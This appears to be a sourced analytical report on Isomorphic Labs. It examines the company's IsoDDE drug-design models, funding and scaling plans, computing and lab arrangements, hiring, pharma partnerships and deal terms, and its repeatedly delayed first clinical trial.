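DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in detailed journal articles and made them accessible to other scientists. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE proprietary, and its report contains very little about how the models work. *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Scientific American's version of a *Nature* article, quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open-source versions of AlphaFold. He called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

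AlQuraishi was most impressed by the results for molecules very different from the training data, which he called "the really hard problem". He thought they suggested that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel". Jaderberg also called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts, but said the company had no plans to reveal the difference. He described it as a combination of computing, data and algorithms, and hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams.

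Outside scientists disagree about which of those ingredients matters most. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, wrote on X that Isomorphic had made "extensive efforts" to work with drugmakers and possibly gain access to their private structures. Nobody outside the company could tell how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making gains with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

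Asked about data, Jaderberg said that Isomorphic has several versions of IsoDDE, and that some, including those it uses with partners, draw on different data sources from the version in the report. The drugmakers' private structures are therefore less likely to explain the February scores, but Isomorphic may have used other private data. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, said only that its overall strategy includes public data, synthetic training data and data it tries to license.

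This matters for the benchmarks. Isomorphic disclosed a cut-off date for its training data, so the test structures should be newer than anything in it. But the date does not show what the data contained. If the training set included unpublished structures, a test protein unlike any in AlphaFold 3's training data could still resemble one in IsoDDE's.

For this reason, *STORM* (2026), which presents a rival affinity model, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons and uses Boltz-2 instead, because anyone can download it. The paper acknowledges that IsoDDE had the highest reported scores on several benchmarks, but argues that the differences "may simply reflect differences in training data".

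Their objection is a good reason not to credit IsoDDE's lead to a better algorithm, but it matters less to someone judging the company. An investor or a patient has no reason to care whether IsoDDE predicts well because of clever design or better data, as long as it also predicts well for the next target. If the advantage comes mostly from data, though, competitors could buy or generate data too. Jory Bell, a partner at the venture firm Playground Global, told GEN that in this field "the special sauce" is in the data and not the model.

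Open-source developers are already trying to catch up with IsoDDE. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* introduced a model called OpenDDE in July 2026. Its developers wrote that limited public information about IsoDDE constrained their comparison. They described OpenDDE as a foundation for a drug-discovery engine, with molecular design and affinity prediction still to come, so it still trailed IsoDDE, at least in the range of tasks it could handle.

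### What more money could improve

In May, Hassabis said the Series B would let Isomorphic "build out our drug design engine at scale" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). "Scale" can mean several things here, and the February results support some of them better than others.

The clearest example of scaling is using more computing power for each prediction. Models of this type start from random noise, so each run with a new random number, or "seed", can produce a different structure. Running the model many times and keeping the structure it scores highest gives it more chances to be right. On the 334 antibody complexes, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions in 39% of cases in the main comparison. With 1,000 seeds per complex, that rose to 59%, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The gain is valuable, but it requires a great deal of extra computing, too much for the company to use on every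 molecule an agent proposes.

Isomorphic could also train larger models on more data. Language model developers have found fairly regular "scaling laws" that relate model size and data to performance. Whether molecular models follow similar laws is less settled, and the OpenDDE developers listed further tests as future work. The supply of public structures is also limited because each one takes laboratory work to produce, which probably explains the company's interest in licensed and synthetic data.

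Finally, scaling can mean using the same engine in more drug programs. *Our Tech* describes IsoDDE as "One engine, applied again and again". This use depends more than any other part of the plan on how well the models generalize. If they needed retraining for every new protein, each program would cost nearly as much as the last.

### From small molecules to other kinds of drug

Hassabis's aim of covering "pretty much all modalities" would require IsoDDE to do more than fit small molecules into pockets. An antibody binds to the surface of its target with flexible loops instead of filling a pocket, and the contact area is much larger. The design problem also differs, because a chemist can add or remove almost any group of atoms on a small molecule, whereas an antibody designer mostly chooses which of 20 amino acids to put at each position in a chain.

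The antibody loop CDR-H3 is usually the hardest to predict because it varies the most between antibodies. IsoDDE placed the loop's backbone within two ångströms of the correct position in 70% of the new complexes, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3 and 43% for Boltz-2. With 1,000 seeds, IsoDDE reached 84%. Predicting the whole interface correctly is harder, which is why only 39% of the predictions in the main comparison counted as high quality, meaning a DockQ score above 0.8. DockQ measures how closely a predicted interface matches the real one on a scale from 0 to 1.

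These are good results, and they make the move into antibodies more plausible than Hassabis's remark alone would. But predicting how an existing antibody binds is only part of designing a new one. The three affinity benchmarks in the report concern small molecules, so they don't show how well IsoDDE would rank antibodies by how strongly they bind. Isomorphic also hasn't published laboratory results for an antibody it designed from scratch.

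Success with one kind of drug may not carry over to another. The OpenDDE developers found only a limited correlation between how accurately a model predicts the way proteins fit together and how accurately it places small molecules. They suggested that the two tasks may depend on partly different data and model designs. Their analysis was preliminary and did not test IsoDDE, which did well at both tasks. Still, it suggests that Isomorphic will have to work on each new kind of drug rather than rely on its small-molecule models.

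Antibodies also need different checks after binding. An antibody has to stay stable in a syringe without clumping, and the patient's immune system must not attack it. Antibodies are also generally too big to enter cells, so most of their targets are on cell surfaces or in the blood. Isomorphic would need separate models, or at least separate training data, for these properties.

Hassabis did not specify which modalities he wanted to add beyond biologics, but "all modalities" could include drugs that don't act on proteins. Small interfering RNAs, for example, silence a gene by destroying the RNA message that a cell uses to make a protein, so knowing the shape of a protein's pocket is of little help in designing them. The startup Inceptive is working with Alnylam Pharmaceuticals on AI to design these drugs, partly by modeling the RNA messages they target, according to GEN.

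### From molecules to cells and disease

Whether a molecule binds to a protein depends mainly on the atoms involved, and this is much the same in a test tube and in a patient. The effects of binding depend on the cell, the tissue and the person.

Adalimumab, the arthritis drug, blocks a protein called tumor necrosis factor, or TNF. In the 1990s, researchers had reason to think that blocking TNF would also help people with multiple sclerosis, another disease in which the immune system attacks the body. But when they tried a TNF blocker called lenercept, patients' relapses became more frequent. A model like IsoDDE could have predicted perfectly how lenercept binds to TNF without predicting this effect on patients.

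A biology model would need to predict such effects. It might estimate which genes a cell will switch on or off when a drug blocks one of its proteins, whether another protein will take over the blocked protein's job, and which patients have the version of the disease that depends on the target. Isomorphic has not said which of these it plans to model. In November it called the existing models inside IsoDDE "foundational simulation models", while Hassabis spoke of "building" the "foundational biology models", which suggests that the biology models are at an earlier stage.

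Isomorphic's new biology models might resemble those of Xaira Therapeutics, a competitor that launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion. GEN reports that Xaira has spent its first years building "virtual cell" models. Its scientists change cells in controlled ways, for example by switching off a gene, and measure each cell's response separately. A model trained on enough of these experiments could predict the response to a change that nobody has tried. Xaira hopes to use such models to find targets, choose patients and predict toxicity.

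None of this information is in the protein structures from which AlphaFold learned. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry on personalized medicine and AI, Isomorphic Labs listed the kinds of data that it considers critical:

- **Genetic data** can show whether people born with a weaker version of a protein are less likely to get a disease. If so, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of helping.
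- **Single-cell data** shows which genes are active in each cell. A gene may matter in one type of immune cell and do nothing in the others.
- **Spatial data** shows where the cells are in a tissue, such as whether immune cells have got inside a tumor or are stuck at its edge.
- **Clinical outcomes** show what happened to the patients, and connect the other measurements to the illness itself.

The company told the inquiry that drugs backed by human genetic evidence are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials. That figure supports using genetics to pick targets, which companies can do without a new AI model. The case for a biology model is that it could combine genetics with the other kinds of data and find causes of disease that can't be found from any single source. Isomorphic has not yet published a result that tests this idea.

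Much of the data is hard to obtain. Isomorphic said it already uses data from UK Biobank (a large British health study), groups of patients, licensed datasets and shared industry projects. But it complained that Britain's health data does "not yet work as a connected system", and that researchers had not added enough single-cell and spatial measurements to patients' records. Money can pay for some of those measurements, but it can't as easily widen access to medical records, which depends on public consent and the government.

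Biology models are also harder to check than models of binding. AlphaFold's developers could compare each prediction with a measured structure, and they had many thousands of structures to train it on. A prediction that blocking a protein will slow a disease may take years and a human trial to confirm, and there are far fewer trials than structures. Developers can test a virtual cell against experiments on real cells much sooner, but a drug that works on cells in a dish often fails in people.

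Toxicity is one example of how far Isomorphic Labs still has to go. 新智元 credited IsoDDE with handling toxicity along with binding and other properties. The company was more cautious in its evidence to Parliament, writing that new laboratory methods could produce training data that "could one day lead to in silico toxicity predictions" (predictions made by computer) at the earliest stages of drug discovery. It may already be able to predict some specific hazards, such as a molecule binding to a protein known to affect the heart. Predicting whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver after three months is a problem for the biology models. Until they can solve it, Isomorphic will have to rely on animal studies and clinical trials, as other drugmakers do.

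## What is planned for computing, laboratories and hiring?

IsoDDE and the new biology models need computing power, experimental data and people, but Isomorphic has published very little about how it will get more of them. It promised "global infrastructure" in November but did not define the term. Most of the detail comes from two interviews with Hassabis, and some comes from the company's job advertisements.

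### What more computing would buy

In May, Garfinkle asked Hassabis what the new money could speed up, and Hassabis named computing first. He added that "it's not the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs". An AGI lab is a company, such as Google DeepMind, that is trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The largest of these companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so Isomorphic could spend far less than they do and still use most of its $5 billion.

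The more computing Isomorphic has, Hassabis said, "the more experiments we can do, the more inferences we can run". He probably meant experiments on the models themselves. To find out whether a new model design is better, researchers have to train a version of it and compare the results. Many ideas fail, so a team may train dozens of small versions before it commits to a large one. Isomorphic evidently wants large models too, since it said in a job advertisement online by April 2026, *Senior Software Engineer, ML Platform (Stability & Infrastructure)*, that it was building "the largest foundation models in biotech".

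Inference means using a model after training it. One prediction takes little computing, but drug design requires a great many. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 antibodies and Isomorphic runs the model 1,000 times on each, the number it used in its February antibody test. If each run takes one minute on one chip, the job would take 19 years on a single chip, or a week on 1,000 chips. The one-minute figure is an illustration, since Isomorphic hasn't published how much computing IsoDDE needs.

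No search can cover every possible molecule, but extra computing lets an agent try more of its ideas, or check the best ones more carefully, before chemists spend weeks making anything.

Isomorphic can train a model once and use it in every program, but each new program needs its own predictions. If the company expands from about 20 programs to the hundreds of drugs a year that Hassabis wants, it could come to spend more on making predictions than on training.

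### Whose chips and cloud

In November, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines". Dina reported the remark while discussing turmoil at Nvidia that was worrying some AI companies. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most of the industry uses to train and run its models, so disruption there could leave customers short of chips. Hassabis's remark doesn't identify a supplier.

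In April Isomorphic was advertising for an engineer to be responsible for its "accelerator (GPU/TPU) infrastructure". TPUs, or tensor processing units, are AI chips that Google designs. Applicants had to be experts in Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, and to know Nvidia's GPUs. Experience with TPUs was only "nice to have". In August the company was looking for another engineer, to work on its inference platform, and RocketList, a jobs site, again listed Google Cloud and Nvidia GPUs among the requirements. In an earlier advertisement on the recruitment site Greenhouse, Isomorphic asked for experience of running production systems on Google Cloud.

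Isomorphic therefore almost certainly does much of its computing on Google Cloud, using Nvidia's chips and probably some of Google's. The advertisements don't show how much work each kind of chip does, or whether Google is the only cloud supplier. Simplify's *Director of Engineering* (2026), a May advertisement for a more senior post, listed knowledge of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Google's. That may just describe the experience a good candidate would have, but Isomorphic could also be using other suppliers.

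Hassabis's assurance is plausible because few drug companies have a parent like Alphabet, which runs a cloud business and designs AI chips. If Nvidia's chips became scarce, Isomorphic could move some work to Google's TPUs. The move would take time, since engineers have to adapt and retest software tuned for a different chip. Isomorphic would also be competing for TPUs with Google's other customers and Google itself. Unless Isomorphic gets its computing free, some of the money from Sequoia, Greenoaks and the other outside investors will go to Alphabet as cloud fees. The price Isomorphic pays is not public.

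Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. The engineer sought in the April advertisement would improve the "global job scheduler", the software that decides which jobs run on which chips and when. The engineer would also build a way to test upgrades without interrupting research and set up monitoring to catch failures early. Bad scheduling can leave expensive chips idle while researchers wait, so this work can give Isomorphic more usable computing power without more chips. The company was already hiring for it before the Series B, and the "global infrastructure" in the November release may partly refer to similar work.

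### Automated laboratories

Isomorphic wants to do fewer experiments per drug. *Isomorphic Labs Rethinks Drug Discovery With AI*, Kravitz's page for Nvidia's podcast, described the company as using AI "to reduce dependence on wet lab experiments" (experiments with real chemicals and cells). The company still needs some experiments, because chemists have to test whether the designed molecules work and the models need measurements to learn from.

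An automated laboratory could provide both. Robots would make a batch of molecules, test them and send the results to a model, which would choose the next batch. Testing is easier to automate than making the molecules, because a robot can repeat the same binding test on thousands of samples. Two drugs that look similar on paper may need different sequences of reactions, and when a step fails, a chemist may have to work out why.

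Hassabis told Garfinkle in May that he had "no doubt" Isomorphic would build such laboratories at some point, "but we want to get the timing right". He said more research was needed on the automation and on "the specific repeatable steps you'd want to automate". His caution makes sense, because a company that builds too early may install machines for steps that its models soon make unnecessary. Waiting too long, however, will mean collecting data more slowly than competitors with robots.

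He may have decided since then that the time has come, but the November release mentions neither robots nor new laboratories.

### Where the experimental data comes from now

Isomorphic currently sends at least some of its laboratory work to contract research organizations, which make compounds and run tests for a fee. Its autumn advertisements for computational chemists in London and Cambridge, Massachusetts, listed overseeing these contractors among a program leader's duties. By using contractors, Isomorphic can start a program without building a laboratory for it and stop paying them when the program ends.

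Using contractors for lab work has drawbacks for a company that trains AI models on the results. Samples may have to travel from the contractor that makes them to the one that tests them, so chemists wait longer to learn whether a design worked. Two contractors may also measure the same property in slightly different ways, and a model trained on both sets of results could treat a difference in method as a difference between molecules.

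Isomorphic has been hiring people to deal with this. Jobs Radar's *Data Management Specialist, London* describes a post for someone who knows the usual laboratory tests for drugs and has experience of "defining robust data exchange standards with third parties". By August, Isomorphic was also looking for an engineer to connect its software to outside systems, according to the jobs site Clera. It could also have a laboratory of its own. In May, Renata's *Isomorphic Labs Jobs* listed a vacancy for a synthetic chemistry lead in London, who might run a laboratory there or direct chemists at a contractor.

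Between the two funding rounds, the company also agreed to help pay for data that it will have to share. In October, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced that Isomorphic, Google DeepMind and Meta were together investing $300 million in its Virtual Biology Initiative. Biohub is a research nonprofit founded by Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The project will develop new technology for measuring cells and produce data for training models that predict how cells respond to interventions. A "foundational biology model" would need this data, so the investment is Isomorphic's most concrete public step towards building one.

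The $300 million is a combined figure, and Isomorphic's share of it could be small. The whole project is nominally worth $1.8 billion, but that total appears to include existing datasets on which the US government had already spent more than $500 million. The US Department of Energy will add at least another $500 million over five years.

Because the data will be open, Isomorphic's competitors can train on it too. Biohub's Alex Rives acknowledged that it is hard to get companies to pay for something everyone can use: "We have to have some incentive for commercial players" (Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). Even without special terms, Isomorphic could benefit by combining the open data with data from its own programs, which competitors don't have.

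### Staff and offices

Isomorphic had 43 employees in 2022 and 71 in 2023, according to Sifted, and 125 in 2024, according to Endole, which compiles British company accounts. By November 2025 it had more than 300. Some of that last increase may be due to how staff were counted, because the 2024 figure is for the British company and may leave out employees of its Swiss or American businesses.

The latest available headcount is "350+" across the three sites, from Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*. Rallies is an investment website and a less reliable source than the accounts, though the number fits the trend. The figure dates from May, so it doesn't include anyone hired with the Series B money.

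Most of the executives work in London, but the chief technology officer, Sergei Yakneen, is based in Lausanne. The office there opened in May 2023 on the campus of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and has since moved to the city center. Isomorphic Labs (2025) described the Lausanne staff as mainly data engineers, software engineers, computational biologists and machine-learning researchers, one of whom was working on models of toxicity and of how the body breaks down drugs.

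The Massachusetts office opened in 2025, according to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1B for AI-enabled drug discovery drive*. Ben Wolf, the chief medical officer, was building the clinical team there by November. The location is sensible because Cambridge has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies and therefore many people who have run drug trials.

The table sorts the jobs that Isomorphic advertised before and after the summer into the four groups of staff it named in May. The jobs come from Isomorphic's own advertisements and from the listings on Renata, Clera, RocketList and refresh.cv's *Isomorphic Labs*.

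| Group named in May | Jobs advertised, April to June 2026 | Jobs advertised, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Machine-learning researchers; a specialist in applying language models | Data scientist for drug discovery |
| Engineering | Director for the machine-learning platform; software engineers | Engineers for the inference platform and for outside systems |
| Drug design | Head of computational drug design; medicinal and synthetic chemists | Computational chemists in London and Cambridge; medicinal chemists in Cambridge |
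| Clinical | Heads of clinical sciences, translational sciences and regulatory affairs | None in these listings |

The clinical row shows that in the spring, when Isomorphic still hoped to start a trial by the end of the year, it was looking for the heads of three parts of its clinical organization. It may have filled those posts by the autumn, which would explain why they are missing from the later listings. But job sites are incomplete. Clera, for example, counted only five vacancies in August and did not include the inference engineer job on RocketList.

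One of the spring vacancies is also relevant to Hassabis's plan to move beyond small molecules. Renata listed a London job leading manufacturing work on "Next Generation Biologics and ADCs". ADCs are antibody-drug conjugates, in which an antibody carries a toxic drug to a particular kind of cell, usually a cancer cell. A company doesn't normally need a manufacturing specialist until it has molecules it might want to produce, so Isomorphic was probably working on biologics at least six months before Hassabis told Bloomberg that the Series C would help pay for them.

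Isomorphic continued hiring through the autumn. In September, *Growth mode* (Gabriel, 2026) listed it among three biotechnology companies that were expanding their staff after a Series B. In October and November, it sought computational chemists, some of whom would each build a team of two or three people, so more vacancies should follow. In late November, after the Series C, the company was still inviting applications in AI, drug development, engineering and operations on its careers page, *Life at Iso*.

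Even with this recruiting, salaries are unlikely to take most of the new money. The $5 billion comes to about $14 million for each of the 350 employees, so even a company several times larger would have plenty left for computing, experiments and trials.

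## What partnerships does the company have, and what would the new ones add?

Isomorphic also gets some of its laboratory work, data and money from other companies. By late November 2026 it had research agreements with four large drugmakers, all for designing molecules against particular targets. The "partner ecosystem" it announced with the Series C is instead meant for finding out how diseases work.

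### The agreements with drugmakers

The table lists the agreements in the order Isomorphic announced them. A milestone is a payment due only if a program reaches an agreed stage.

| Partner | Announced | Scope | Upfront payment | Possible milestones | Who develops the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Not stated |
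| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion | Not stated |
| Novartis (expansion) | February 2025 | Up to three more programs | Same terms as 2024 | Same terms as 2024 | Not stated |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets and modalities | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Johnson & Johnson |
| MSD | November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Undisclosed sum | Undisclosed sum | MSD |

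Isomorphic announced the Lilly and Novartis agreements on the same day, when it had about 90 employees. Hassabis called them "lighthouse partnerships", according to Endpoints News, and both were for targets that are hard to drug. Isomorphic Labs (2024) described Lilly as its first pharmaceutical partner but did not give the number of targets.

Isomorphic did not specify who would develop the drugs from either agreement. However, Lilly and Novartis would both pay royalties on net sales (Isomorphic Labs, 2024), so they almost certainly expect to run the trials and sell the drugs themselves.

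Novartis added programs to its partnership with Isomorphic Labs after a year. Isomorphic Labs (2025) quoted Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, as saying that the drugmaker had chosen "particularly challenging targets" for the first programs. She added that the work had explored new kinds of molecule that traditional methods could not reach. Novartis can see laboratory results that outsiders can't, so its decision to expand is better evidence of progress than Isomorphic's own account. The evidence is still only moderate, because Novartis will owe most of the money only if the programs succeed. Isomorphic's partnerships page, *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, mentions no similar expansion with Lilly.

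The Johnson & Johnson agreement has a clearer division of labor. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would make the computer predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson would run the laboratory tests and take responsibility for advancing the programs. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Isomorphic, wrote that this responsibility extends "through development".

This was also the first of the agreements to go beyond small molecules and include the design of biologics, so Isomorphic had a customer for biologics ten months before the Series C. Isomorphic said its engine could handle antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues (small molecules that make two proteins stick together).

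The MSD agreement, announced two days after the Series C, gives Isomorphic an option it did not mention when it announced its earlier deals. MSD will handle preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales, but Isomorphic may pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). The new $5 billion makes this option easier to afford, but Isomorphic would lose the money it contributed if the drug failed.

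MSD will also supply some of its private data for IsoDDE (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). This could improve the engine's predictions for the chosen target, especially if the data includes failed compounds, which companies seldom publish. It is unclear whether Isomorphic may use the data in its other programs. MSD has a pressing reason to look for new cancer drugs, since its patents on Keytruda will expire and the drug brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

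### How the payments work

Isomorphic disclosed more terms for its first Novartis agreement than for any other deal. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and to cover "select research costs". The recipient normally keeps an upfront payment even if the research produces nothing.

The $1.2 billion is the most Isomorphic could earn in milestone payments. The two companies have not published what triggers them, but contracts like this often include a payment when the partners choose a drug candidate, others as it moves through human trials, and another when a regulator approves it. More may follow if yearly sales pass certain thresholds. Later payments are usually much larger than early ones.

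Divided evenly, $1.2 billion comes to $400 million for each of the three targets. Suppose that, for each target, Isomorphic would receive $10 million when a drug enters phase 1, $30 million when it enters phase 3, $110 million on approval and $250 million for very high sales. These amounts are invented, but they add up to the right total. Now suppose that the three programs turn out as follows:

- The first produces an approved drug with modest sales, which earns Isomorphic $150 million.
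- The second produces a drug that enters phase 1 and fails in phase 2, which earns $10 million.
- The third never produces a candidate and earns nothing.

Including the upfront payment, Isomorphic would receive $197.5 million, or 16% of the possible $1.24 billion, even though one approved drug from three early programs would be a very good result.

To collect the full amount, Isomorphic would need all three programs to succeed and all three drugs to sell extremely well. Even if each program already had a drug in phase 1 with a one-in-ten chance of approval, the chance of three approvals would be one in 1,000. A drugmaker may also drop a promising program because a competitor's drug is ahead or because its priorities have changed. Any payments Isomorphic does receive could be spread over more than a decade.

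On top of the $1.2 billion, Novartis would pay royalties that start at a mid-single-digit percentage of net sales and rise to the low double digits as sales grow. If the rate were 5% on the first $1 billion of yearly sales and 10% on the rest, a drug selling $2 billion a year would earn Isomorphic $150 million a year. After eight years of such sales, the royalties from this one drug would equal the maximum milestone payments for all three targets.

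Isomorphic Labs (2024) said the Lilly and Novartis agreements together could be worth nearly $3 billion, excluding royalties. The upfront payments totaled $82.5 million, less than 3% of that. Dubach argued in the blog post *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that drugmakers structure such deals to lose "almost nothing" if the drugs fail. He is right that most of the money depends on clinical results that don't exist yet, but "almost nothing" is a little too strong, because Novartis also pays for some of the research and commits its own scientists.

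The same $82.5 million is less than 2% of the Series C. Unless the undisclosed payments from Johnson & Johnson and MSD are very large, Isomorphic depends on its investors for most of its cash. The agreements are more useful for providing experimental results and getting drugs tested without Isomorphic paying for the trials. In exchange, the company gives up most of the income from any drug that succeeds.

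### What the partner ecosystem is for

Novartis chose its three targets, so it took on the risk that one of them turns out not to matter in the disease. Even then, Isomorphic would have done its part of the work.

The partner ecosystem would help with the earlier step of choosing what to target. Partners could identify a protein worth targeting, find a way to tell which patients have a particular form of a disease, or provide evidence that a popular target isn't worth pursuing. Isomorphic could use this knowledge in several programs, including those it wholly owns.

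Rheumatoid arthritis shows why the company would need outside help. Adalimumab works well for many patients but does little for others, who presumably have inflammation that depends less on the protein it blocks. To find out what drives their disease, researchers could compare joint tissue from patients who improved with tissue from patients who did not. IsoDDE can't supply that tissue or the patients' histories. Several kinds of organization could contribute to such a project:

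- **Hospitals** have patients, tissue samples and records of how treatments turned out. They can also take samples before and after treatment, which shows what a drug changed.
- **Biobanks** store samples and health data from large numbers of people, many of them healthy when they joined. Researchers can look for genetic differences between those who later became ill and those who did not.
- **Data producers**, such as sequencing companies and specialized laboratories, can run new experiments on cells when nobody has the necessary measurements.

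In February 2026, MSD made an agreement with the Mayo Clinic, a hospital system, for access to patients' clinical and genetic data with identifying details removed. MSD plans to use the data with AI models of cells and hopes to understand diseases better and choose better drug targets, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *Merck Enters into Collaboration with Mayo Clinic to Advance AI-Enabled Drug Discovery* (2026). Isomorphic is not part of this agreement, but one of its own could look similar.

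Isomorphic Labs named no members of its ecosystem in the November release. It invites interest from drugmakers, biotechnology companies, contract research organizations and other "pioneering" groups on its partnerships page, but the only current partners it describes there are the four drugmakers. It already uses data from UK Biobank, but researchers can apply for access to that data, so using it doesn't show a special partnership.

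MSD's agreement is much more like the Lilly and Novartis deals than an ecosystem partnership, because its stated aim is to find small molecules for one cancer target. MSD does contribute data, and the agreement came just after the announcement, but neither MSD nor Isomorphic has described it as part of the ecosystem.

### The Virtual Biology Initiative

The Virtual Biology Initiative, to which Isomorphic committed money in October, is the closest public example of the research that the ecosystem is supposed to support. Biohub launched it in April as a five-year effort to produce the measurements and technology needed for predictive models of human cells (Biohub, 2026). Researchers will expose many types of cell to drugs, genetic changes and other interventions and record how the cells respond.

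Existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, thinks an accurate model will need data on billions and eventually trillions, according to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. Some of the money will therefore go to better instruments, including microscopes that can image huge numbers of cells in living tissue.

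Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) put the total commitment at $1.8 billion in "funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology". The total includes existing federal datasets, which the US National Institutes of Health will contribute. It also appears to include $500 million that Biohub had pledged in April, with $400 million for new technology and $100 million for research at other institutions. Only about $800 million was therefore new money in October. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic, Meta and the Department of Energy committed that money, which will pay for laboratory measurements, modeling and computing.

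The other participants include the Broad Institute, the Allen Institute and the Gladstone Institutes in the United States, the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, and the international groups behind the Human Cell Atlas and the Human Protein Atlas. Nvidia is providing computing support and expertise.

Isomorphic's share of the three companies' $300 million is undisclosed. An equal split would make it $100 million, or 2% of the Series C, but the other two companies are much larger and may well be paying more. Jaderberg called Isomorphic "a founding member", although it joined five months after the launch. He said the work required more data than "any single organization can produce today", so even a company with $5 billion has a good reason to share the cost.

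Isomorphic also gets early access, because commercial funders can use the data exclusively for a year before it becomes public, as Constantin reported. Rives expects the first dataset in about a year, so the funders could have parts of it to themselves until roughly the autumn of 2028. The advantage is limited because Google DeepMind and Meta get the same early access and the government-funded data has no exclusive period. Biohub also plans to approach drug companies next, so some of Isomorphic's competitors could become funders.

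There is no public evidence that this commitment is part of the Series C plan. Biohub announced it almost six weeks before the round, and Isomorphic did not mention the initiative in its November release.

The initiative would also supply only part of what Isomorphic needs to understand disease. Rives expects accurate predictive models of cells within five years, an ambitious target. Even if the project meets it, Isomorphic would still need partners with medical records, tissue samples and treatment results.

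## When will the first drugs enter clinical trials?

Isomorphic has no public date for its first clinical trial. Hassabis originally expected the trial to start by the end of 2025, and later by the end of 2026. In November 2026 he declined to give a new target, but his comments suggested 2027. A first dose before the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely.

### The record of targets

Hassabis set the first target in January 2025, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan," according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year*. TelecomTalk's *Isomorphic Labs to Begin Trials for AI-Designed Drug by Year-End*, which relays a Financial Times report from the same week, gives the same deadline.

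In July 2025, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, sounded just as confident. He said the next big milestone was clinical trials, "starting to put these things into human beings", and that the company was "staffing up now" and "getting very close" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*).

By September, less than four months before the original deadline, Hassabis had become more careful. He was still optimistic about cutting drug discovery to "a matter of months, instead of years", as he said in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). But he said only that the company had the "first few proof points" for moving drugs towards trials, and he declined to give a timeline, according to Sri's *Google DeepMind Chief Eyes Radical AI-Powered Shift In Drug Discovery Speed*.

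In Davos on 20 January 2026, a year after the first target was announced there, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay. In April, Jaderberg told an audience in London that the company was preparing for human studies, but the news site Mugglehead noted that he gave no firm date.

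When the Series B closed on 12 May, Quartz and *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* both reported that Isomorphic was aiming for the end of 2026. But in an interview with Garfinkle published on 27 May, Hassabis declined to give a timeline. "We're in pre-clinical with a bunch of our programs," he said, adding that there were "enough data points if you want to extrapolate". He may have become less sure of the date in those two weeks, or the earlier reports may have repeated his January target.

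In November, Hassabis would not give Bloomberg an updated target. Dina reported that he said Isomorphic was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. A day later, the investment site HedgeCo wrote in *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) that the filings were for the company's "first oncology program". Cancer is a plausible guess, since Clinical Trials Arena reported in 2025 that Isomorphic planned to test cancer drugs first. But Isomorphic did not mention any filing in its release, and Dina's account of the interview does not link the submissions to a disease.

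### The "misspoke" explanation

In May 2026, Hassabis explained the missed 2025 deadline by telling Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had been referring to preclinical trials, which the company had since begun, according to Quartz. Pratty (2026) gave the same account in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*.

Hassabis may have misspoken in the live discussion. The fullest version of his remark, in SCI's *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, is loosely worded. He began with what "we and others" were trying to do, ended with drugs in "the clinic trials", and included "I think" and "hopefully".

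But most of the evidence is against his explanation. "Clinical" means involving patients or volunteers, and people in the drug industry rarely call laboratory and animal work "trials". In March 2025, two months after the panel, Isomorphic used the phrase "into the clinic" in a press release heading about its aim of advancing its programs, and presumably someone checked the wording. Murdoch's phrase "into human beings" in July can't refer to preclinical work. Reuters also reported no correction when Hassabis moved the target in January 2026, which would have been a natural time to make one.

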